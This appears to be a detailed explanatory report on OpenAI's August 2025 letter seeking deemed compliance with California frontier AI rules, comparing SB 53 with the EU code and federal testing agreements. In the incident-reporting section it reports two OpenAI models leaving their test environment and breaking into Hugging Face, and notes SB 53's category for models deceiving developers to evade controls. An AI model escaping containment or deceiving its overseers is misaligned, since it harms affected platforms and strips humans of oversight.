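# OpenAI's August 2025 Letter to Governor Newsom on Harmonizing Frontier AI Rules

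## What did the letter ask for, and what was California deciding at the time?

On 11 August 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom of California about the state's plans to regulate frontier models, the largest and most powerful AI systems. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked the state to "consider frontier model developers compliant with its state requirements" once they had either signed a framework such as the European Union's code of practice for AI or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency. California's legislature was then a month from its final votes on SB 53, a bill requiring the largest developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Newsom signed an amended version on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January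 2026.

Lehane proposed an arrangement known as deemed compliance, in which meeting one condition legally counts as meeting a different set of requirements. Lehane joined the two conditions with "or", so a developer could have met California's requirements by signing the EU code, even without a federal agreement, or by having a federal agreement without signing the EU code.

The conditions are also easy to meet on paper. The European route requires only a signature, which signals a provider's intent to adhere to the code, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The federal route requires entering a "safety-oriented" agreement, but Lehane set no minimum for its contents. Nor did Lehane suggest that anyone compare the substitute with California's own requirements before accepting it, or review it if a developer later broke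 the code or let its agreement lapse. Lehane came closest to claiming equivalence in remarking that the EU code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". Lehane made no such claim for federal agreements, and instead praised the federal government's testing expertise.

Elsewhere in the letter, OpenAI proposes more loosely that California integrate the EU code's provisions and federal agreements "into any compliance pathway". That wording could allow something narrower, such as credit for only the duties that overlap. But OpenAI explicitly requested the broad version, and repeated that request publicly the next day. According to Lehane, the company had already announced that it would sign the EU code and had committed to working with the federal agency, so it stood to qualify by both routes.

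### The two substitutes, and a date that does not fit

The EU code is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted to help providers of general-purpose models meet their safety, transparency and copyright duties under the EU's AI Act. The Act is binding, and the code is one voluntary way to comply with it. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code came out on 10 July 2025, and providers who sign it can show that they comply with the Act by adhering to it.

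Lehane mainly had in mind the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, a federal agency that tests models under agreements with their developers. According to Lehane, OpenAI had committed to evaluations of its models' "national security-related capabilities". The request also covered any other "relevant" federal agency and any "parallel regulatory framework" like the EU code.

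The letter appears to get a date wrong, though its request doesn't depend on it. Lehane wrote that "last week" OpenAI had become the first US AI company to announce its intent to sign the EU code. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* announced that intent, on condition that the EU's AI Board approve the text. MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025) dates the announcement to 11 July, exactly a month before the letter. The Commission planned to publish the list of signatories on 1 August, which is also too early to be "last week". Perhaps Lehane's staff worked from an older draft or confused the announcement with the signing. The claim to be first among US companies is consistent with MLex's report, which counted OpenAI as the second leading AI company to commit, after France's Mistral.

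### The smaller requests

Lehane also asked California to keep supporting smaller developers and startups. He said the state should exempt them from rules that larger companies can more easily bear, and should avoid "a liability regime that pushes them out of California". The concern about liability fits the state's previous AI safety bill better than the one then pending, which focused on disclosure and had already been amended to add a revenue threshold to spare small firms.

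Lehane closed the letter by writing that if California took up the proposal, OpenAI "would be excited to consider being the first to sign" a "California Approach" that reinforced the federal and European standards. He did not say what a company would be signing, and OpenAI promised only to consider signing.

On 12 August OpenAI (2025) published the letter alongside a post with a different emphasis. The post opens with a choice between national standards and a "patchwork of state rules", and cites 1,000 bills in state legislatures that year. It puts the federal route first, with CAISI as the example, and the EU code second, as something "which we also signed", whereas the letter puts Europe first. The post keeps the plea for startups but omits the reference to liability and the offer to sign a California Approach. A reader who saw only the post would take the proposal to be mainly about federal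 primacy.

### What California was deciding

Neither document names SB 53, but reporters connected the letter with it, and the timing strongly supports that reading. The bill was the state's main proposal on frontier model safety, and it was awaiting a hearing in the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 20 August.

SB 53 was also a second attempt. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, had carried SB 1047 through the legislature in 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarised that earlier bill in *SB 53 (Wiener)*, its July analysis of the new one. SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and submit to outside audits. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state board to oversee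 them.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading. He was fairly open to a state acting by itself, the question Lehane would raise a year later. In his veto message, which CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces in part, he wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

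Newsom then commissioned a report, published in June 2025, from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. The experts endorsed no particular bill but recommended more openness about developers' safety practices, a system for reporting incidents, stronger whistleblower protections and third-party assessments. Wiener rewrote SB 53 around those recommendations. Until then it had been a modest bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

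In outline, the bill as it stood on 11 August would require a large developer to write, publish and follow a "safety and security protocol" (called a frontier AI framework in later drafts) explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks and reduces them. The developer would also have to publish a transparency report with each new model. It would have to report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), to the Attorney General within 15 days, or to the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. From 2030, it would also have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had followed its protocol.

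Under the bill, companies would define their own protocols, make them public, and then have to follow them, according to remarks by the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, reported in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The bill itself prescribed no safety standard, so Lehane was asking California to waive a company's duty to disclose and follow its own rules.

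### From the letter to the signature

The Appropriations Committee took up the bill on 29 August. Its chair, Buffy Wicks, announced that the bill would pass with the third-party audits removed and the threshold for covered developers raised from 100 million to 500 million, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2025). Wicks did not say what the 500 million referred to, and secondary accounts have since confused the point. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*, for instance, describes a law for companies with more than $100 million invested in their model and more than $500 million in revenue, but the enacted law has no investment test.

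Changes to the bill's text explain the confusion. In the spring, the bill set a threshold of $100 million in training costs. The July drafts replaced that with a threshold based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, then added a separate test of annual revenue, which happened to start at $100 million too.

| Version of SB 53 | Training test | Revenue test |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Computing power costing at least $100 million | None |
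| 8 July | More than 10^26 operations | None |
| 17 July (current on 11 August) | More than 10^26 operations | Over $100 million a year |
| 2 September | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million a year |
| 5 September, and as enacted | More than 10^26 operations for every "frontier developer" | Over $500 million a year, counted with affiliates, for a "large" one |

At least one opponent lost track of the bill's changes. The Assembly's floor analysis of the 2 September text, the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), gives the $500 million revenue figure but also prints a letter from the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, attacking a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold" that was no longer in the bill.

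At the start of September, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage criticized the letter on X. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, he called it "very disingenuous" for OpenAI to present itself as a champion of federal leadership when it had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation.

A larger set of amendments followed on 5 September, after negotiations that included the governor's office. The second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)*, listed the ways the bill had narrowed since July. The maximum civil penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. Contractors lost the whistleblower protections. Developers no longer had to publish risk assessments for models they use internally, and would instead send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.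 The Attorney General lost the power to redefine who counts as a large developer.

Some changes added requirements. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold, whom the July text had left out, now had to publish a short transparency report and report incidents. The new text also let the Office of Emergency Services designate federal rules for some purposes, a provision loosely similar to what Lehane had wanted. The committee attributed the narrowing to "opposition concerns" without naming OpenAI. Lehane's letter had not asked for an end to the audits or a higher revenue threshold, so the timing alone is poor evidence that the letter caused those changes.

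According to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September, the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 29 to 8 the next day, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

### Whether OpenAI opposed the bill

The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), the Senate floor analysis of 12 September, lists eight registered opponents of the bill, all business or trade associations such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce. It does not list OpenAI as an opponent or a supporter. The legislative record therefore gives little support to GovTech's description of Meta and OpenAI as among the "largest and most vocal opponents" of SB 53.

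Those lists, which Senate staff verified on 9 September, are incomplete. They omit the AI developer Anthropic, whose representative spoke in support two days later, and the Chamber of Progress, whose letter against the bill the same analysis quotes at length. An organisation's absence from the lists therefore does not prove that it took no position.

Still, the committee hearing of 11 September suggests the same thing. No one from OpenAI spoke, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked Wiener why the large platforms were taking no position. Wiener replied, "I can't speak for them," and noted that they had not come. Transformer's reporters had heard that the industry was mostly taking its complaints to Wiener's office that year.

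On the public record, "vocal opponent" is therefore too strong a description of OpenAI, but "neutral" would also be misleading. The company asked the governor for a rule that, if added to SB 53, would have kept the bill but exempted OpenAI from its requirements.

### The same trade, five months earlier

OpenAI had already raised the idea on 13 March 2025, when Lehane (2025), then its vice president of global affairs, sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy the company's proposals for a national AI plan. The first section is headed "Preemption", the legal term for federal law overriding state law. In it Lehane proposed that AI companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", through a single "front door" under the Department of Commerce, perhaps a remodelled US AI Safety Institute. The government would test models and learn about their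 risks. Participating companies would get, among other things, classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts, and relief from the 781 AI bills that Lehane counted in the states.

The relief was to include protection from state rules on "frontier model security". Lehane's example was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months before. Tech.co's *OpenAI Asks Trump for Relief From State AI Regulations* quotes a blunter version from an interview at the time, in which Lehane said part of the incentive for working with the federal institute ought to be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff".

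OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to the submission that overriding state law "will require an act of Congress", and Congress had passed no such act by August. The letter to Newsom avoided the need for one by asking California to stand aside by choice, which a state can do without anyone's permission. The federal part of the bargain was otherwise much the same as in March, with companies cooperating voluntarily in exchange for freedom from state requirements.

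The European half of the request was new, and it was in tension with the earlier document. In March Lehane had complained that some of the state bills were "modeled on the European Union's regulation of AI" and warned that such laws could burden American companies to China's advantage. By August OpenAI had committed to the EU code. Since it would be carrying out those duties in Europe anyway, it had an obvious reason to want California to count them toward its own requirements.

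## Would the EU code or a federal agreement have covered what SB 53 required?

Either would have covered only part of what SB 53 required. The EU code deals with most of the same subjects and is stricter on several, but its signatories send most of their information to a European regulator, whereas SB 53 makes developers give it to the public and to California. A federal testing agreement covers almost none of the bill's duties, going by the terms that have become public.

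Lehane claimed only that the code's requirements were similar to "many" of those California was considering, which was largely true. But rules with similar requirements can still differ in who sees the documents and who can act on them.

The table compares the enacted law, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), with the safety and security chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The AI Office is the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models.

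| Duty under SB 53 | EU code | CAISI agreement (known terms) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Write and follow a framework; give it to the AI Office; publish a summary only where necessary | Not covered |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Give the AI Office a much longer report; publish a summary only where necessary | Testing before release, with no known duty to publish |
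| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Not covered |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Assess those risks, with no regular filing on unreleased models | Not covered |
| Protect whistleblowers | Non-retaliation is an example of a healthy risk culture | Not covered |
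| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | No direct counterpart | Not covered |
| Pay up to $1 million per violation | No penalties in the code; fines under the AI Act | None known |

### Who gets to read the documents

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to post its framework on its website. The framework must address ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it secures unreleased model weights and how it uses outside assessors. Like the August bill, the law sets no standard for what the framework must say on each topic. If the company materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change.

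Signatories of the EU code also write a framework, and they must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. They only have to publish summaries of the framework and of their report on each model, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summaries can leave out sensitive commercial information. Signatories don't have to publish a summary of the report if the new model is about as safe as an earlier one that meets the code's conditions.

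The letter's critics objected mainly that accepting the EU code in place of SB 53 would sacrifice public disclosure, and the code supports their objection. A pseudonymous Substack writer, nomadsvagabonds, made this argument in *The Safe Harbor Trap*. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* similarly judged that the enacted law goes further than the EU on transparency because it requires developers to post their frameworks publicly.

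The practical size of the gap depends on what "necessary" means, which the chapter doesn't define. Signatories agree to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, so the AI Office could argue that publication is usually necessary. A company could reply that informing the regulator was enough. Developers can't make that argument under SB 53, although it lets them redact trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

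Critics can also overstate their case. The code's safety chapter requires signatories to hand over their frameworks and model reports without being asked, but *The Safe Harbor Trap* describes the code as largely a matter of giving regulators and customers information on request.

### Where the code requires more

The biggest difference in the code's favour is that signatories commit not to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model unless they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. SB 53 contains no such limit. It requires a developer to describe how it considers risk before deploying a model and then do what it described, so a company with a lenient framework can comply by following it.

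The code also requires much more evidence. Before releasing a model in Europe, a signatory must write a report that explains in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and includes the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. SB 53's transparency report can be short. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results.

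The code also requires more external testing than SB 53 does. Under the code, qualified independent evaluators must test a model unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company has searched for evaluators and failed to find any. After release, the company must also give independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. SB 53 only requires a large developer to disclose how far third parties were involved, so a developer that involved none could comply by saying so.

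The August 2025 version of SB 53 was stronger than the EU code on auditing because it still required annual independent audits. The code has no exact equivalent, since signatories assess their own adherence to their frameworks, normally once a year.

The code also covers more kinds of harm than SB 53. Signatories must consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation, and then look for other risks, such as those to fundamental rights. SB 53 covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and that happen in one of three specified ways. The casualty threshold was higher when Lehane wrote. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* gives it as more than 100 people in the July version.

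A company that followed the EU code in full would do much of the work needed for the documents SB 53 requires, and probably more testing than California requires. Its remaining work under SB 53 would mostly be publishing and filing. That supports Lehane's point that the two regimes overlap, but it also means that complying with both should take a signatory relatively little extra work.

### Incidents, internal use and whistleblowers

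The code sets shorter reporting deadlines than SB 53 for most incidents. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. It then has to send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. SB 53 allows 15 days for every critical safety incident, but it also sets a 24-hour deadline when there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, which the code does not. The August bill would have sent the 15-day reports to the Attorney General, but they now go to the Office of Emergency Services.

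The code and SB 53 also require reports of different events. If someone steals a model's weights, the code requires a report even if nobody is hurt, while the enacted SB 53 requires one only if the theft leads to death or injury. The September amendments had narrowed some of the bill's categories to events that cause actual harm. But SB 53 requires a report, even if no harm follows, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The code's list of reportable events has no such category, although a near miss can oblige a signatory to revise its report on the model.

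OpenAI confirmed that two of its models left their test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. OpenAI had signed the EU code, which gives signatories five days to report a serious breach, but Benifei's complaint doesn't establish that OpenAI missed that deadline. Under SB 53, a break-in that injured nobody and caused no catastrophic damage would be reportable only if it met the law's test for deception.

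Internal use is a clearer gap. Large developers must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The code requires signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, and their reports must describe how they use a model to build or test others. But the report isn't due until a model goes on the market, so a company could use a powerful model internally for months before it had to send one to the AI Office.

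SB 53 gives enforceable whistleblower rights to employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers may not retaliate against these employees for reporting serious dangers or violations, or use contracts to silence them. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that employees can sue and recover their legal fees. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says the enacted law also protects contractors, but the final text covers only employees.

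The code asks signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture" and gives not retaliating as one example. The EU's separate directive on whistleblowers, which the code leaves intact, would probably do little to help an employee in San Francisco.

The code's safety chapter has no counterpart to SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements. The ban extends to a large developer's statements about whether it is following its framework, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

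### What a federal agreement covers

OpenAI's agreement dates from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, and CAISI has since renegotiated it to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The full text does not appear to be public, but the agreement's known subject, national security-related capabilities, is narrower than SB 53's.

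OpenAI can almost certainly leave its federal agreement, though the exact terms of exit are unknown. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson described the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as "ongoing" and based on updated memoranda of understanding. Such memoranda usually record the parties' intentions without binding them as a contract would, and no known federal law requires OpenAI to take part.

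The best public guide to what these agreements contain is a set that CAISI signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. This testing is useful and SB 53 doesn't require it. Government testers may also know things about weapons that a company's staff do not. But none of the known terms requires a company to publish a framework, report incidents to California or protect employees who raise concerns. The terms also don't appear to let CAISI block a release.

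The agency has changed since Lehane recommended it. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), from the same Associated Press investigation, adds that the agency has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. It had appointed a director, Chris Fall, only that spring.

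Federal testing in general has become less transparent. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them. If California had accepted federal agreements in place of its own disclosure rules, Californians would now have little way to learn what the tests involved or what the results were.

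### Signing the code and complying with it

Lehane asked California to treat developers as compliant "when they sign onto" a framework like the EU code. That would have given a signature more legal weight than the EU gives to following the code. In the EU, signatories also have to adhere to the code, and its safety chapter states that even adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

A company can also sign only part of the code. According to the European Commission, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Lehane didn't specify which chapters a company would need to sign. Because the code is tied to a European law, its reporting duties mostly depend on a company releasing a model in Europe. A signatory that released a model in California but not in Europe might not have to report on it to the AI Office.

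Timing would have made the problem worse. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only nine days when Lehane wrote, and the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make those models comply. If SB 53 had included Lehane's rule, a company could have signed the code and ignored it for the law's first seven months, and neither California nor the Commission could have acted during that time.

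That gap has now closed. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Either figure could far exceed California's maximum penalty for one violation.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Providers of the riskiest models received additional questions, according to Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), *EU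 AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. No fine or recall appears to have followed so far.

The European route is therefore much more substantial than it was in August 2025, but it still gives California no right to see what a company files with the European Commission and no power to act if the Commission chooses not to.

### Harmonization and substitution

*The Safe Harbor Trap* usefully distinguishes harmonization from substitution, although the post misquotes the letter in several places. Harmonization aligns definitions and cuts duplicate paperwork while each authority keeps its power to enforce. Under substitution, complying with one regime automatically counts as complying with another, so the second authority has nothing to enforce.

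Lehane used the language of harmonization, writing of "harmonizing state-based AI regulation with emerging global standards", but his central request was for substitution. It would have gone further than substitution as the post defines it, since a developer would have needed only to sign the other framework.

SB 53 includes some harmonization measures. A developer can meet the transparency-report duty by including the required information in a larger document, such as the system card that AI companies often publish with a new model. The developer's framework must explain how it incorporates national and international standards. The law also provides a way to meet its incident-reporting duties through federal rules. Otherwise, its duties apply in addition to those under other laws, so a developer that meets a European obligation must still comply with SB 53.

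### A hypothetical case

Suppose a developer has $2 billion in annual revenue and has trained a model large enough for SB 53 to apply. It has a testing agreement with the federal government but has not signed the EU code. It releases the model in California without publishing a framework.

Under Lehane's proposal, the company would be compliant because it had entered the agreement, regardless of whether federal testers had examined this model or what they had found. Read literally, the proposal would also excuse the company from publishing a transparency report and from telling California about a later incident.

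The company has violated SB 53. The Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million over the missing framework, and again over a missing transparency report. The federal agreement would be a defence only where SB 53 "strictly conflicts" with a contract between the company and a federal body. If such a contract prohibited the company from revealing classified test results, the company could withhold them. An agreement to let the government test a model wouldn't normally stop a company from publishing its own safety practices.

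The result would be different for a smaller company, such as one with $300 million in revenue. SB 53 would require it to produce a short transparency report and incident reports, but not a framework, and it would not face the law's civil penalties, which apply only to large developers.

If the larger company signed and followed the EU code, it would have to write a framework for the AI Office. It could then meet much of California's requirement by publishing that document on its website, with any redactions the law allows.

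## How well do the letter's arguments and its critics' replies hold up?

Lehane supported the proposal with arguments about duplicate rules, small developers, government testing, China and OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Several are partly true, but none shows why a signature or a federal agreement should replace the duties in SB 53.

Most of the published criticism came in September, after legislators had removed the audits and raised the revenue threshold, so the critics were partly judging the letter against a milder bill than the one pending when Lehane wrote it.

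Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes a newsletter as thezvi, made the harshest case. In *OpenAI #14* he called the letter "deeply bad faith" and its main request "very close to saying California should have no AI safety regulations at all". He wrote that under the proposal, California would accept lip service to the EU code, or any voluntary safety agreement with the federal government, as meeting all its requirements. He objected that Lehane never explained why even full compliance with the code would achieve SB 53's aims, and that Lehane treated a promise to run some national security tests as a comprehensive regulatory regime. Mowshowitz took the "California Approach" to mean "do nothing", and regarded the rest of the letter as patriotic and pro-business rhetoric.

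Mowshowitz was mostly right about the request itself. According to Transformer, most frontier AI companies except Meta had signed the EU code by early September. Lehane's rule would therefore have immediately exempted nearly all of SB 53's main targets, and Meta could have gained the same exemption by making a federal agreement. State rules would still have applied to a developer that neither signed the code nor made a federal agreement, so "no AI safety regulations" is a slight exaggeration.

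Some other critics described the letter less accurately. Transformer called the proposal a "free pass" for companies that comply with looser federal or international guidelines. But the EU code is stricter than SB 53 on several subjects, and Lehane asked only that companies sign it. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* appears to place the request after SB 53 became law, but Lehane wrote the letter seven weeks before Newsom signed the bill.

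More seriously, the essay by nomadsvagabonds presents ten numbered passages as quotations from Lehane, but none matches the published letter word for word. Some differ only slightly, while others include whole sentences that Lehane did not write. The errors don't all favour the essay's case. One invented passage has Lehane asking California to recognize compliance with other frameworks, which is more demanding than the signature he proposed. The quotations are unusable, but the essay's arguments are still worth considering.

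### Duplicate rules

Following several sets of rules costs money even when they largely agree, because lawyers must check each text and staff must report the same facts in different formats. The states were already diverging. According to the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, New York's legislature had passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, which would give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under California's bill. OpenAI warned in its 12 August post that such a patchwork "could slow innovation without improving safety".

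This is a good argument for common definitions, forms and deadlines, but a weaker one for Lehane's waiver. If California had accepted the EU code, New York's 72-hour deadline would not have changed. Lehane hoped California would create a model for other states, but gave no reason to expect them to copy it.

He also did not name any duplicated requirement or estimate any cost. Wiener had similarly complained that OpenAI's 2024 letter against SB 1047 did not criticize "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*.

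In September the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet made more specific objections. They said a company could face a $1 million penalty for a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to fix violations. Their complaint had some merit, because the committee's July amendments had given companies 30 days to correct a first minor violation without penalty, and the September bill had no such grace period. The bill did, however, tie penalties to the severity of the violation. The trade associations also argued that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days of an incident, but the bill already dealt with much of that problem by letting developers amend their reports.

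In a letter that the Senate Rules Committee reproduced, the Chamber of Progress went further and argued that developers would have to plan for "every conceivable misuse scenario". This claim is hard to reconcile with a bill that covered only catastrophic risks and let companies decide how to handle them.

The critics thought SB 53 imposed almost no burden. Mowshowitz wrote that removing the audits had eliminated nearly all of the burden. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also annotated the letter, dismissed the idea that the bill was "super burdensome" as nonsense. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September, saying it would formalize what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were already doing.

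That answer leaves out the legal risk. A company can drop a voluntary practice when it becomes inconvenient, but under SB 53 it could face a penalty for failing to follow its own framework. Transformer noted that published safety policies could also help courts decide what counts as reasonable care in lawsuits against AI companies. A developer could therefore have good commercial reasons to dislike the law even if the paperwork were trivial.

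But much of the law's value also comes from those legal consequences. Anthropic argued that without SB 53, companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. Lehane's waiver would have removed California's protection against that, along with the burden on companies.

### Small developers and the comparison with CEQA

Lehane warned against creating a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation". CEQA is a 1970 law that requires public agencies to study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. Opponents can challenge the review in court, which can delay construction for years. OpenAI said in its post that CEQA had made housing dramatically harder to build because people had not understood its broader impacts, so the comparison was mainly a warning about unintended consequences.

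Mowshowitz called the CEQA comparison a non sequitur. nomadsvagabonds pointed out that SB 53 has no project-by-project review and no way to block a particular project, and suggested that California's privacy rules were a closer comparison. That reply is convincing, because CEQA can cause delay when a builder needs an approval that opponents can challenge. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to get approval before releasing a model, and only the Attorney General can seek the law's civil penalties, so a competitor or campaign group could not use them to hold up a release. Legislators could add such powers later, but that would be a reason to oppose the later bill.

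Lehane's plea for startups was largely unnecessary, because a revenue threshold added to the bill in July already spared most of them. The bill also applied only to developers using enormous amounts of computing power. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, said this meant companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more on training.

OpenAI's own post weakens the case for excusing bigger companies. In it, OpenAI wrote of compliance burdens that "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot", and SB 53 placed its main duties on large firms, including OpenAI.

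The trade associations wanted nearly the opposite of what Lehane wanted. They complained that SB 53 required too little of small developers, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small company could build an influential and potentially risky model. Newsom's expert group had raised the same concern about thresholds based on a company's size. The Chamber of Progress argued in a single letter both that the bill would burden startups and that its threshold might miss dangerous smaller models.

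Mowshowitz wrongly wrote that SB 53 covers only developers that spend $500 million on computing power for training. The $500 million threshold applies to annual revenue, so a company with $600 million in revenue could be fully covered after spending far less than $500 million on a large enough training run. His broader point still holds, because very few startups train models on that scale.

Brundage misread the letter too. He saw "vague implied threats" to slow down products or pull out of California. Lehane did mention a liability regime "that pushes them out of California", but "them" refers to smaller developers and startups. Lehane never said that OpenAI would leave or delay a product. Brundage may have been influenced by OpenAI's 2024 letter, in which chief strategy officer Jason Kwon predicted that SB 1047 would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state, though Kwon didn't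 threaten to move the company either.

### Who can test a model

Lehane's best argument was that national bodies can do testing that a state cannot, "including testing that requires access to sensitive information and national security expertise". To judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, testers need to know which details are dangerous, and the federal government has knowledge about weapons that it cannot share freely.

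nomadsvagabonds called the argument "partially true" and agreed that California should not run its own tests involving classified biological threats. "Classified" is the essay's word, as Lehane wrote only of "sensitive information". Mowshowitz conceded less, and rejected as false the claim that California lacked the capacity "to handle this". If he meant specialised weapons testing, the essay's concession is more plausible. If he meant administering SB 53, Lehane had not said that California couldn't.

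The argument fails mainly because SB 53 requires California to receive reports, protect whistleblowers and enforce disclosure, not to test models. California's Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on eight more staff and outside consultants, according to an estimate in the Senate Rules Committee's analysis. The staff would be lawyers, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. The estimate included reviewing incident reports, a task the September amendments moved to another office.

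Lehane also described both of his substitutes, CAISI and the EU code, as "national frameworks" with the capacity for testing, which obscured the difference between them. CAISI is an agency that employs testers, whereas the code is a document whose signatories must carry out or arrange much of the testing themselves. Brundage similarly objected that the letter equated an imperfect but real regulation with a voluntary agreement to run some tests.

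Lehane's advice that states encourage developers to work with expert agencies is sensible on its own. California could follow it without waiving any requirements, for example by letting a company summarize federal test results in its transparency report.

### Competition with China

Lehane wrote that Chinese companies "are unlikely to abide by US state laws" and would benefit if inconsistent standards burdened their American competitors. He asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if regulation had held back California's aerospace and technology industries.

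The first claim is plausible. SB 53 does not exempt foreign developers, but California would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no staff or assets in the United States. The second depends on how much the law slows American companies down, and Lehane offered no estimate. His argument is also hard to reconcile with his praise for the EU code, which OpenAI was volunteering to sign and which requires more evidence and testing than SB 53. If SB 53's duties would give China a meaningful advantage, OpenAI should have worried more about the code's.

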